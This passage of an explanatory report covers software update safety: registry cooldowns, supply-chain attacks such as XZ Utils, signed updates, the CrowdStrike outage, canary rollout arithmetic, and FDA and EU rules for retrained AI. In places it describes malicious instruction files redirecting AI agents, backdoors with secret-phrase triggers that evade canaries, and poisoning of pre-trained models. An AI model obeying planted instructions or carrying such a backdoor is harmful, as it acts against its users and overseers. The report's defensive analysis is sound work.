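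The risk to early users is also unevenly spread. Scott Takes' *Dependency cooldowns are unfair; we should use phased rollouts instead* opens with developers in Melbourne starting work on 31 March, the day of the axios attack. Someone can be first to install a bad version just because of their time zone. The post proposes a staged rollout instead, which could spread this risk more fairly if it chose the first group at random.

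### Holding a release at the registry

Paterson would move the wait from the user to the registry. A maintainer would upload a new version as usual, but the registry would hold it in a queue for some days before ordinary users could install it. In the meantime, scanners could examine it, the registry could display what had changed, and volunteers could try it.

Unlike separate cooldowns, a queue requires no configuration and protects developers who install packages by hand. It also gives the real owner time to discover a theft. In most of these attacks the owner didn't authorise the release, so notifying them that a new version had entered the queue could be enough to stop it. A stolen account would be much less useful to an attacker if the owner had several days to cancel the release.

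The message has to reach the owner by a route that the attacker doesn't control. During the LiteLLM attack, FutureSearch recorded that the owner's account had closed the public discussion of the problem as "not planned" and hundreds of bots were flooding it with comments. FutureSearch concluded that the attacker had very likely taken over the owner's accounts, in which case an email to one of them would have achieved little.

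Paterson's main precedent is Debian, a version of the Linux operating system. A new package normally waits between two and ten days before it enters Debian's "testing" edition. People who run the "unstable" edition receive it earlier, so Debian still relies on early users, though they have chosen the risk. A package registry that gave new versions only to scanners would lose that help, which would put it in the last row of the table. It would need enough volunteers to replace the people who now test new versions by accident.

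Queues also slow down honest maintainers. One of Brockmeier's readers described having to update three or four packages in turn, each depending on the last. With a three-day queue at each step, a chain of four would take 12 days. Another reader suggested letting anyone install a queued version by asking for it explicitly, which would avoid the delay while still protecting people who update automatically.

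Exempting security updates from the wait is more dangerous in a central queue, because one mistaken exemption releases the update to everybody. With separate cooldowns, each project makes its own exemptions. Debian lets uploaders shorten the wait by marking a package as urgent, so it has to trust them. Paterson suggests that registries sell faster human reviews to companies in a hurry, but still require every automated check to finish. This is a better design than a simple exemption, because a release that waits less gets more scrutiny.

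Paterson is applying the same idea to instructions for AI agents. Agents can now download text files with instructions for a task, and a malicious file could redirect an agent much as a malicious package can take over a program. Paterson's project is a shared library of such files, in which a moderator and the agent's owner both review each upload before other agents can read it.

Woodruff agrees that queues would be better but thinks it would be hard to take instant publication away from people who are used to it. PyPI had not announced a plan for a queue when Brockmeier wrote in April 2026, so users who want to wait mostly have to set up the delay themselves.

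### Attackers who wait, and XZ Utils

Past attacks were short partly because the attackers had no reason to wait. If most projects wait three days before updating, an attacker can publish code that does nothing suspicious for four days. GitHub acknowledges that a cooldown does little against a dormant backdoor, a compromised build system or a maintainer who sabotages a package. Woodruff's count therefore shows how cooldowns would have worked against attackers who weren't expecting them, and the benefit could shrink as attackers adapt.

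A cooldown still makes a stolen account less useful, even to an attacker who is willing to wait. A scanner can read code that hasn't run yet, and the longer a malicious release is public, the more likely the account's owner is to notice a version they didn't publish.

These protections don't work when the attacker is a trusted maintainer. XZ Utils is a set of compression tools found in most Linux systems. Over more than two years, someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work, gained the maintainer's trust and obtained the right to publish releases. In late February 2024, Jia Tan released a version with a backdoor that could give the attacker remote control of some machines. A second backdoored version followed in March.

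The developer Andres Freund discovered the backdoor on 29 March, about five weeks after the first release, while investigating why logins on a test system took half a second too long. Cooldowns of three, seven or 14 days would all have expired by then. A notice to the maintainers would have been useless because one of them was responsible. Debian's short wait also failed to keep the backdoored versions out of its testing edition.

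They never reached Debian's stable edition, which most Debian servers run and which adopts new versions only about every two years. Delaying security fixes that long would be disastrous, so Debian copies each important fix into the old version of the software without the other changes. Users then get urgent repairs quickly while still waiting for everything else.

This is probably the best answer to the fast-lane problem, because reviewers have to examine only a small change, and a malicious feature elsewhere in the new version doesn't come with it. But skilled people have to prepare a separate fix for every old version, and few package registries have anyone to do that. GitHub's three-day wait takes very little work and deals with hasty thieves. Debian's system takes much more work, but it also protected most of its users from a patient insider.

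Comparing a release file with the project's public source code can help against some insiders. Part of the XZ backdoor was in the release file but not in the public source code. Paterson notes that scanners now examine finished packages and can detect such differences. Waiting a few days helps against this kind of attack if a scanner makes the comparison during the wait.

### Signed updates, forced rollbacks and withheld fixes

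Publishers sign updates with secret keys. If a publisher uses only one key, anyone who steals it can approve any update. The Update Framework, a public design for software update systems, is meant to limit the harm when attackers steal keys.

One of its main defences is to require several signatures. A project might have three keys and accept a release only if at least two of them have signed it. If each key has an independent chance *q* of being in an attacker's hands, the chance that the attacker can approve a release is:

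3*q*²(1 − *q*) + *q*³

When *q* is 1%, this comes to about 0.03%, compared with 1% for a single key. But requiring too many signatures lets one absent keyholder block an urgent fix. The table uses a 1% chance that attackers hold each key and a 10% chance that each keyholder is unreachable.

| Signatures required | Chance that an attacker can approve a release | Chance that the project can't approve a fix |
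|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.03% | 2.8% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.001% | 0.9% |
| 5 of 5 | practically zero | 41% |

Requiring two of three signatures is safer and more reliable than using a single key, so this protection needn't slow corrections down. But this assumes that the keys are kept separate. If a build system holds all three and signs automatically, an attacker who takes over the build system gets them all. LiteLLM's attackers got in through its build process, so extra signatures would have helped only if some of the keys had been elsewhere.

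Signatures would have been more useful in the Cursor case. The attacker could change the files on the delivery server, but the original registry, Open VSX, never contained the malicious copies. The editor could have rejected those copies if it had checked each download against a list signed with keys kept off that server.

An attacker can also do harm with genuine software. In a forced rollback, the attacker sends a machine an old version with a valid signature and a known security hole, then exploits the hole. The Update Framework prevents this by numbering the signed lists that describe the available software. Each machine stores the highest number it has received and rejects any list with a lower one.

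This doesn't prevent a legitimate rollback, because the project can sign a new list, with a higher number, that points to the older software. Developers also commonly recover from a bad release by publishing a fixed one with a higher version number. Anthropic replaced the tampered version 2.1.313 of its extension with a clean 2.1.314, and LiteLLM followed its two malicious versions with 1.83.0.

An even simpler attack is to withhold updates. An attacker who controls a machine's connection, or a server that delivers updates, can keep sending the machine the same signed list after newer ones are released. The machine treats its software as current because the signatures are valid and no version number has gone down. The attacker then waits for someone to publish a vulnerability in that version.

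The Update Framework deals with this by giving each list an expiry date. The project also frequently re-signs a small file that confirms which list is current. If that file expires after one day, an attacker without its key can hide a new release for at most about a day before the machine detects that something is wrong. The key has to be on a server that is always online, which makes it easier to steal. A thief could use it to hide updates for longer, until the other signed lists expired, but couldn't use it to install malicious software, because the key can't approve new software.

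A cooldown also withholds updates, though by the user's choice, so it should end early if the installed version turns out to be malicious or vulnerable, as it does in Hex. Otherwise a developer who had installed a bad version by hand could wait three days for the clean one. An operator should also be able to tell a deliberate wait from an interrupted supply of updates. If the machine keeps downloading the signed lists throughout the cooldown, for example, the operator can see that a newer version exists and how long the machine has been waiting to install it.

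Attackers can also try to block a correction by misleading the people who run the registry. A quarantine on PyPI makes every version of a project unavailable, including the safe ones, so false reports about a security fix could stop people from installing it. PyPI still has good reason to act on a credible warning before it finishes investigating, because it can reverse a quarantine quickly. It had lifted the quarantine on LiteLLM by 20:15 UTC on the day of the attack, less than ten hours after the first malicious version appeared.

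## CrowdStrike's July 2024 update: urgent content sent to every machine at once

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, not an attack, crashed Windows computers at airlines, banks, hospitals and emergency services, among others. According to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024), the update affected about 8.5 million machines. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services. CIO Dive puts the losses of Fortune 500 companies alone at more than $5 billion.

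### Why content had a faster channel than code

CrowdStrike's Falcon product installs a program called a sensor on each of a customer's computers to look for signs of an attack. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, where it can observe and block almost anything on the machine. A fault there can stop the whole computer, whereas a fault in an ordinary app usually stops only that app.

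CrowdStrike corrected the sensor through two channels. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes one of them, which delivered new program code in numbered releases. The company tested each release, used it internally and gave it to early adopters before offering it to everyone. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind.

The other channel carried threat-detection content, the patterns the sensor looks for. Because this content is data, engineers could respond to a new attack technique without changing the sensor's code. Adam Meyers, a senior vice president at CrowdStrike, told a subcommittee of the U.S. House of Representatives that the company released 10 to 12 content updates a day and sent each one to all customers in one session. IT Brew's *CrowdStrike exec apologizes to Congress for July outage* (2024) reported that the updates also got less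 quality assurance than code.

CrowdStrike had a good reason to send content quickly, since a detection rule is useless if it arrives after the break-in. But the 19 July update, which was meant to gather data on "possible novel threat techniques", doesn't seem to have been urgent. It went out quickly because CrowdStrike sent all content that way. In the cost model for hold times, the harm from waiting (*h*) was probably small for this update, while the possible loss (*L*) was enormous.

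### The missing twenty-first input

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a sensor version released in February 2024, which added a feature for monitoring some of the ways Windows programs exchange messages. The feature's definition listed 21 fields that a detection rule could check, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values.

The mismatch did no harm for nearly five months, because every rule had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never had to read the missing value. On 19 July CrowdStrike released two more rules, one of which required a specific match in that field. The code had no check against reading past the end of a list, so the sensor tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20 and crashed Windows.

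A program called the Content Validator had checked the file before release. It found nothing wrong because it compared the new rules with the feature's definition, which also listed 21 fields. OpenAI's A/B test for ChatGPT had a similar weakness.

CrowdStrike's other tests missed the mismatch too. The automated tests used 12 fixed cases, all with a wildcard in the 21st field. A stress test in March succeeded, and four earlier rules released in March and April caused no problems. The company trusted these results and the validator, and didn't run the new rules in a working sensor before sending them out. Running them on a single test machine would probably have crashed it almost at once.

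### 78 minutes to withdraw the file, ten days to recover

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. Machines that were offline for those 78 minutes were not affected. If the crashes were spread evenly, about 109,000 machines crashed every minute.

Withdrawing the file didn't repair machines that had already crashed. The sensor's driver loads early when Windows starts, so an affected machine could crash again before it downloaded the corrected file. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) advised customers to restart machines on a wired network, which connects faster than Wi-Fi, so the corrected file was more likely to arrive in time. If that failed, somebody had to repair the machine by hand, and might also need a recovery key if the machine was encrypted.

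CrowdStrike introduced automated repairs on 22 July. More than 97% of its Windows sensors were back online by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July, when the remaining gap was no larger than the normal weekly variation.

An update on customers' machines is harder to reverse than a change to a system prompt, because each machine has to work well enough to receive the rollback. One solution is for the machine to recover by itself. At the House hearing, Representative Eric Swalwell pointed out that another security company, Symantec, had crashed customers' computers with a faulty update in 2007. Symantec then built a way for machines to return automatically to a working state, began releasing updates incrementally and removed code from the kernel.

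### What CrowdStrike and Microsoft changed

CrowdStrike corrected the number of inputs, added the missing check to the sensor and began testing every new rule before release. It also began releasing content updates in stages, first to its own machines, then to customers who have chosen early access, then to everyone else. At each stage it collects data on how the update affects machines, and it can roll the update back before it spreads further.

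Customers can get content updates early, wait for general release, add their own delay or refuse updates. Meyers told the subcommittee that CrowdStrike can't override these choices, even for a serious threat. A customer who chooses a long delay will get some urgent protection late, but nobody can remove the delay by persuading CrowdStrike that an update is urgent.

The new controls don't guarantee a long wait. CrowdStrike's *Content update policy* gives a sample "conservative" policy for critical systems that delays three types of content by 24 to 72 hours but adds no delay for rapid response content, the type that caused the outage. Customers who copied this policy would still get each update after the early adopters, but their protection would depend on how long CrowdStrike waited between the two stages.

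Microsoft also changed its rules for companies that make Windows security software. *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) says that members of Microsoft's programme for these companies must release updates gradually, monitor the effects and test their incident response plans. CrowdStrike said it met all the new standards. Microsoft's announcement doesn't give a minimum size or duration for each stage, so two companies could both comply while waiting very different lengths of time between stages.

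Microsoft has also been trying to make such failures less damaging. On 17 November 2026 it released a platform that lets security products monitor and block activity without running their own code in the kernel. According to Microsoft's *What's next*, CrowdStrike plans to support it in Falcon in the first quarter of 2027. CrowdStrike describes the platform as a way to "augment" its protection in the kernel, so Falcon will probably keep some code there. Experts told CIO Dive that software outside the kernel can respond more slowly and be easier for malware to disable, which gives security companies reason to be cautious about leaving it.

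Another new feature, quick machine recovery, lets a Windows machine that can't start properly download a repair. It addresses the problem that made the 2024 outage last so long. But Microsoft leaves it off by default in the Pro and Enterprise editions of Windows 11, so at many businesses it will work only if administrators turn it on.

### How many sessions a canary needs

A staged rollout can catch a fault only if the canary group uses the new version enough for the fault to appear. CrowdStrike's file would have needed very few machines. Other faults are much rarer. Suppose a new version of a coding assistant deletes a user's file in one session out of 10,000. If *p* is the chance of the fault in one session, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* independent sessions is:

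1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Setting this to 95% and solving for *n* gives:

*n* = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

When *p* is one in 10,000, the canary needs about 30,000 sessions, or about 46,000 to raise the chance of seeing the fault to 99%.

Traffic then determines the minimum hold time. A canary group with *r* sessions an hour needs *n*/*r* hours to collect *n* sessions. The table shows the time needed to collect 30,000.

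| Sessions a day, whole product | 1% of traffic in the canary | 10% of traffic in the canary |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 30 days | 3 days |
| 1 million | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10 million | 7 hours | 43 minutes |
| 100 million | 43 minutes | 4 minutes |

The developer of a popular product can therefore test an update much faster than the developer of a product with few users. In a product with 10 million sessions a day, this fault would delete files in about 1,000 sessions every day after a full release, compared with about three sessions in a canary of 30,000.

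A larger canary group lets the test finish sooner but crashes more machines if the fault is common. A first stage of 10% could have crashed about 850,000 of the machines that failed in July 2024, while a stage of 0.1% would have crashed about 8,500. An operator can get most of the benefit of both sizes by starting with a tiny group, which quickly reveals obvious faults, and then widening it to look for rare ones.

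CrowdStrike took 78 minutes to withdraw its file, so limiting the file to a small group of machines for the first two hours would probably have been enough to catch the fault. Detection might have been slower with fewer machines, though. A machine that can't start also can't report an error, so the operator would need to treat a loss of contact as a sign of failure.

### When 30,000 sessions aren't enough

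The figure of 30,000 assumes that someone recognises the fault the first time it happens. A crash is easy to recognise, but insecure code may look normal. If the operator's monitoring detects only one bad session in ten, the canary needs about 300,000 sessions.

Faults that look like existing ones are even harder to detect. Suppose the old version of the coding assistant already crashes in 10 sessions out of 10,000, and the new version crashes in 11. The increase is again one in 10,000, but the operator can no longer tell from a single crash that the new version has a fault. To have a 95% chance of detecting the increase, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the operator has to compare about 2.3 million sessions on the new version with the same number on the old one. At 100,000 canary sessions a day, this takes 23 days.

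The canary group also has to resemble the people who will get the update later. If a fault affects only one model of laptop, 30,000 sessions from people who don't own it won't reveal the fault. CRN's *Microsoft OS Security CVP Weston Is Working With Competitors* reports that Microsoft requires staged releases partly to prevent "false assumptions" about location and hardware. A four-minute canary could easily miss users in most time zones, however many sessions it collected. To catch a fault that appears only after a program has run for two days, the rollout has to be held for at least two days.

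Frequent updates also make failures harder to trace. At CrowdStrike's rate of 10 to 12 a day, holding each update for one day would leave about 11 in the canary stage at any time. If a machine failed, engineers would have to work out which update was responsible, or whether two had conflicted.

### How security companies stage their updates

Palo Alto Networks' *Cortex secure deployment practices* describes weekly content updates that go to the company's own machines, then to 10% of customers' machines, then to the rest. Customers can add a delay of up to 30 days. Microsoft sends monthly updates for its security product, Defender, to users of a beta channel, then to a preview channel, then to the remaining machines, starting with 10% of them. It advises customers who set up their own stages to update less valuable machines first.

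A fixed schedule works badly if too few people use the new version during the trial. In September 2025 the security company WithSecure gave a minor update to a pilot group and planned to release it to everyone a week later. Its *Countercept agent for Windows 2025-09-08 update* (2025) announced another week of the pilot because the company hadn't collected enough data to confirm that everything worked. Given the arithmetic, an operator should decide how many sessions it needs and extend the hold until it has them.

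An operator can also set a rule that stops a rollout automatically, such as when more than 1% of the canary machines lose contact within ten minutes. Such a rule would have been useful to CrowdStrike, which released its file just after midnight on the US east coast. But it also lets an attacker block a security fix by enrolling many machines in the canary group and making them appear to crash. The operator should therefore investigate each automatic stop and be able to restart the rollout.

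### Backdoors that no canary can reveal

A canary release of any size can miss a backdoor. If the backdoor's trigger is a phrase that only the attacker knows, no ordinary user will type it during the trial. The chance of seeing the fault in one session, *p*, is then zero, so the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* sessions, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, is also zero for any *n*. The attacker can wait for the full release before using the phrase.

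The fault in CrowdStrike's sensor was much like a backdoor, except that nobody had planted it. A rule that required a specific match in the 21st field would trigger it. The staged rollout of the February sensor version didn't reveal the fault because no such rule existed yet. Engineers could have found it by testing each field with something other than a wildcard, as CrowdStrike now does. They can't find a backdoor triggered by a secret phrase this way, because there are far too many possible phrases to try.

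### What a second approver adds

Since a canary can't reveal a well-hidden backdoor, somebody has to examine the change and where it came from. If every change needs approval from a second person, an attacker has to control two accounts or find an accomplice. The rule would also have made it harder for an xAI employee to change Grok's prompt in February 2025 without asking anyone. At 15 minutes per update, review at CrowdStrike would take at most three hours of a reviewer's time each day.

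A second approver is less useful against honest mistakes. A reviewer who compared CrowdStrike's new rules with the feature's definition would have found 21 fields in both and approved the rules, as the validator did.

Adding more reviewers soon stops helping if they all look at the same material. Suppose that 10% of faults don't show in the material, and that each reviewer independently misses 20% of the others. One reviewer misses 28% of all faults, two miss about 14% and three miss about 11%. Adding more reviewers can't reduce this below 10%. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that a second reviewer is often worthwhile, and that an operator who wants to do better should add a different kind of check instead of a third reviewer.

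CrowdStrike's experience also gives reason to doubt that a heavier process is enough by itself. The mismatch first got through the slow channel, in a February release that had passed automated and manual tests, a staged rollout and certification by Microsoft. That certification tests the sensor with the content that exists at the time. Running the new file on one machine would have done more to prevent the failure than any of those checks, though one accident can't show whether companies with heavier approval have fewer failures overall.

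Senior approval makes most sense for exceptions. Palo Alto Networks lets urgent releases depart from its normal stages "with executive approval only". Requiring approval should discourage staff from calling routine updates urgent, and it makes someone responsible for the decision. But an executive is better placed to judge whether a threat justifies the risk than whether a file will crash Windows, so an urgent update should still run on a few test machines first, which takes only minutes.

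## Changes approved in advance: US medical-device plans and the EU AI Act

Microsoft certified CrowdStrike's sensor with the detection content that existed at the time, and CrowdStrike then kept changing the content. Medical-device regulators have a similar problem with AI, because a device that passes review this year may run a retrained model next year.

In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A manufacturer that retrained its model every month could need twelve submissions a year. In 2019 the FDA proposed an alternative, the predetermined change control plan, and Congress put it into law in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the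 changes it intends to make, and it submits the plan when it first applies to sell the device. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission.

### The three parts of a plan

The FDA explains what it expects in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which it reissued in August 2025. A plan has three parts:

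- **The description of modifications** lists each planned change, the reason for it and how often the manufacturer expects to make it. The manufacturer also has to say whether software will make the change automatically or a person will be involved, and whether every device will change in the same way. The FDA recommends a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test.
- **The modification protocol** covers how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. It sets the pass mark in advance. If a new version fails and the manufacturer can't trace the failure to something outside the plan, it must record the failure and drop the change.
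- **The impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone, then considers how the changes affect one another and what they do together. OpenAI's April 2025 update shows why this matters, since each of its changes had looked beneficial alone.

A plan can't change a device's intended use. The FDA also thinks most changes to the conditions or patients a device is for are too hard to judge in advance. In one of its invented examples, software that analyses photographs of skin has a plan for adding new smartphones whose cameras meet a minimum standard. The manufacturer can add those phones without a new submission, but it needs one to use a thermal camera or to offer the software directly to patients.

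A planned change also falls outside the plan if the manufacturer doesn't make it the way the plan describes. In another example, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as planned, but has to use a different method of establishing the right answers for its test, so it needs a new submission. Releasing such a change without one is generally illegal, and the FDA can seize the device or seek a court order. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, confirm that some changes still need a new submission under the reissued guidance.

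### An intensive-care alarm

The FDA's first example is software that monitors intensive-care patients' heart signals, blood pressure and oxygen levels and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain it to reduce false alarms. The plan requires a significant reduction and limits how far the software's sensitivity (the share of real emergencies it detects) may fall.

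The FDA leaves the numbers blank. Suppose the original device detects 90% of emergencies and the plan allows a loss of at most three percentage points. The manufacturer has to show that the loss is smaller than that even after allowing for chance. If *p* is the sensitivity and *m* is the permitted loss, a standard formula for the number of emergencies needed to test each version is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*)/*m*²

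This gives a version truly as good as the original an 80% chance of passing, and a version exactly at the limit a 2.5% chance. The table assumes the hospitals supplying test data record a combined 20 emergencies a day.

| Permitted loss of sensitivity | Emergencies needed per version | Time to collect them |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 560 | 28 days |
| 3 points | 1,570 | 78 days |
| 2 points | 3,530 | 176 days |
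| 1 point | 14,110 | almost 2 years |

The plan doesn't have to limit how often the manufacturer updates the device, but a strict limit on the size of each change still slows updates if every update needs fresh test data. The manufacturer could reduce the amount of data needed by testing the old and new versions on the same recordings.

The limit applies to the difference from the original device, and the FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original and the previous version. These comparisons guard against the kind of slow decline that frequent updates could cause in Cursor's coding model.

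In the FDA's example, the retrained model meets the targets, so the manufacturer updates the label, informs users and releases it. In a second version, the retrained model can predict instability before it begins. Doctors would find this very useful, but the plan contains no method for testing predictions, so the manufacturer needs a new submission before it can advertise the ability.

Fibresolve, a device that helps doctors diagnose a lung disease called idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, has been through this process. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update made under the plan that the FDA had authorised with the original device. The new version had to meet the original accuracy targets on patients whose data had not been used to train it, and do no worse than the old version in subgroups of patients.

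### How many devices have a plan

Few manufacturers use these plans. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, studied 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them, or 5.4%, had a plan, according to Eglovitch's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (2026). *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found a higher rate in a different sample, with plans for 28 of 168 devices authorised in 2024, or 16.7%.

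Neither count shows how many plans allow automatic updates. The FDA is willing to consider such updates, though it says they add complexity and suggests that manufacturers limit how far they can go. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes Fibresolve as "locked", meaning its model stays fixed between updates, so Fibresolve provides little evidence about devices that learn continuously.

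### The EU's rules for systems that keep learning

The EU AI Act's high-risk category extends beyond medicine to AI used in recruitment, education and policing, and in many other regulated products. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. Depending on the system, either the provider or an outside body carries out the assessment.

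The provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification" under Article 43(4). Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider didn't plan in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Much like the American plan, Article 43(4) exempts changes to a system that keeps learning, and to its performance, if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

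Article 15(4) also covers feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence the data it later learns from. For example, a recruitment system might learn from the careers of people a company hired, after its rankings had determined whom the company interviewed. It would have no data on how the people it rejected would have performed. Providers must eliminate or reduce this risk as far as possible, and take measures against any loops that remain.

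Article 15(5) requires providers to have measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to poison the training data or any pre-trained components. The rule on pre-trained components matters for companies that build on other people's models, since an attacker can plant in a model behaviour that appears only after harmless retraining.

None of these duties applies yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists separately, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The National Law Review reported both dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

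The European exemption is also vaguer than the American one. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how much detail a provider must give about its planned changes. A provider could try to describe them so broadly that almost any retraining would fit. The same paper calls the FDA's plan the most developed model available elsewhere. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that the International Medical Device Regulators Forum has finalised principles for agencies that want to adopt such plans, so regulators may converge on something similar.

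### What a limit on the size of a change can prevent

If an attacker or a group of mistaken doctors gives the intensive-care alarm bad feedback, that feedback can influence the next version, but it can't change the pass mark, which the manufacturer set before the data arrived. It shouldn't be able to influence the test data either, because the FDA recommends that manufacturers keep test data out of the developers' reach and generally collect it at different hospitals from the training data. The FDA also asks what controls would stop somebody from maliciously adding or deleting data. The A/B test that OpenAI relied on in April 2025 had no such separation from the training signal.

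A limit on size can reject a harmful version even if nobody has noticed an attack, whereas a hold time protects users only if somebody finds the problem during the wait. But the limit protects only what the test measures, and an average can hide a large loss in a small group. If 5% of patients have a particular heart condition, sensitivity could fall from 90% to 30% among them and stay the same for everyone else, and the overall loss would be only three points. The FDA therefore asks manufacturers which high-risk subgroups they will test separately. Even then, a backdoor would pass if its trigger never appeared in the test data.

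Frequent retraining also weakens the test. A version exactly at the permitted limit has a 2.5% chance of passing by luck. If the manufacturer tests 20 such versions independently and releases any that pass, it has a 40% chance of releasing at least one. Reusing the same test data weakens the test in a different way, because developers gradually learn what does well on it. The FDA asks manufacturers how they will prevent this but sets no maximum number of times the data can be used. A plan that allows frequent updates should probably set one.

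The separation also doesn't protect against a careless manufacturer. The company collects the data, runs the test and decides whether the new version has passed. The FDA reviews the method beforehand. When the company next applies, the FDA doesn't intend to re-examine changes that followed the plan.

### Models that change in ways nobody can list

A plan works best for a device with one job and a clear measure of success, and a chatbot that answers medical questions has neither. Retraining it to explain test results more clearly might also change how it responds to a suicidal patient, and no manufacturer could list every such effect beforehand. Lenz (2026) adds in *Regulating a Moving Target* that a generative device's performance may drift even without a distinct modification.

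The manufacturer may not control the changes. Many companies build products on a model that another company runs and can update at any time.

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which it describes as neither guidance nor a change of policy. One idea in the paper is to specify the tests in advance instead of the changes. Before release, a device would be tested on benchmarks for skills such as recognising an emergency and resisting malicious prompts, and the manufacturer would repeat them after a modification. Independent clinicians could also review samples of the device's real answers.

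The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) strongly supports this trade, arguing that a study before release measures only one version at one moment. Innolitics is a consultancy that helps companies get devices authorised, so its clients would benefit from lighter requirements. Lenz is more sceptical that the FDA will make the trade, because it has suggested it for other devices but been reluctant to do it in practice.

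With monitoring, patients use a faulty version until somebody detects the fault. Innolitics suggested in 2024 that manufacturers rerun a fixed test every night to catch unannounced changes by an outside model developer. That could reduce the detection time to about a day for faults the test covers. It would be safer to stay on a fixed version of the outside model, as Innolitics also advises, and test each new version before switching. This restores the check before release, but only while the outside developer keeps the old version running.

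The paper had received more than 500 comments by November, with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The EU's separate rules for general-purpose models don't require the developer to get each change approved. But under Article 43(4), a company that builds a high-risk system on such a model needs a new assessment if the model's developer releases an update that the company didn't plan for and that affects compliance.

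### Urgent repairs

Another objection is that a manufacturer might have to wait for permission to fix a dangerous fault. Both regulators partly address this. The FDA's 2017 guidance on software changes covers devices that go through 510(k), the agency's most common review route. A manufacturer normally doesn't need a new submission for a change that only strengthens cybersecurity or only returns the device to the specification the FDA last cleared. Rolling back a bad update would often fit the second description.

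Under the EU AI Act, an unplanned repair counts as a substantial modification, which requires a new assessment, only if it affects compliance or changes the system's purpose. Many small repairs therefore need no new assessment. Article 20 requires a provider that finds its system doesn't comply to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. Article 46 lets national authorities temporarily allow some systems into use before their assessment is finished, for exceptional reasons such as protecting people's lives.

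These exemptions don't cover every urgent correction. If the intensive-care alarm missed a new kind of medical emergency that the plan didn't mention, returning to the old version wouldn't help, and retraining the model to detect it could require a new submission. In the meantime, hospitals would have to stop relying on the alarm to detect that kind of emergency.

A good plan can reduce the number of such cases. The FDA lets manufacturers name events that will trigger retraining, such as a decline in the device's accuracy, so a company can get a type of repair approved before anyone needs it. The company can then make the repair without another FDA review, as long as it passes the agreed tests. The company would also be wise to keep some test data unused, because otherwise it might need 78 days to collect enough emergencies to show that an urgent repair works.
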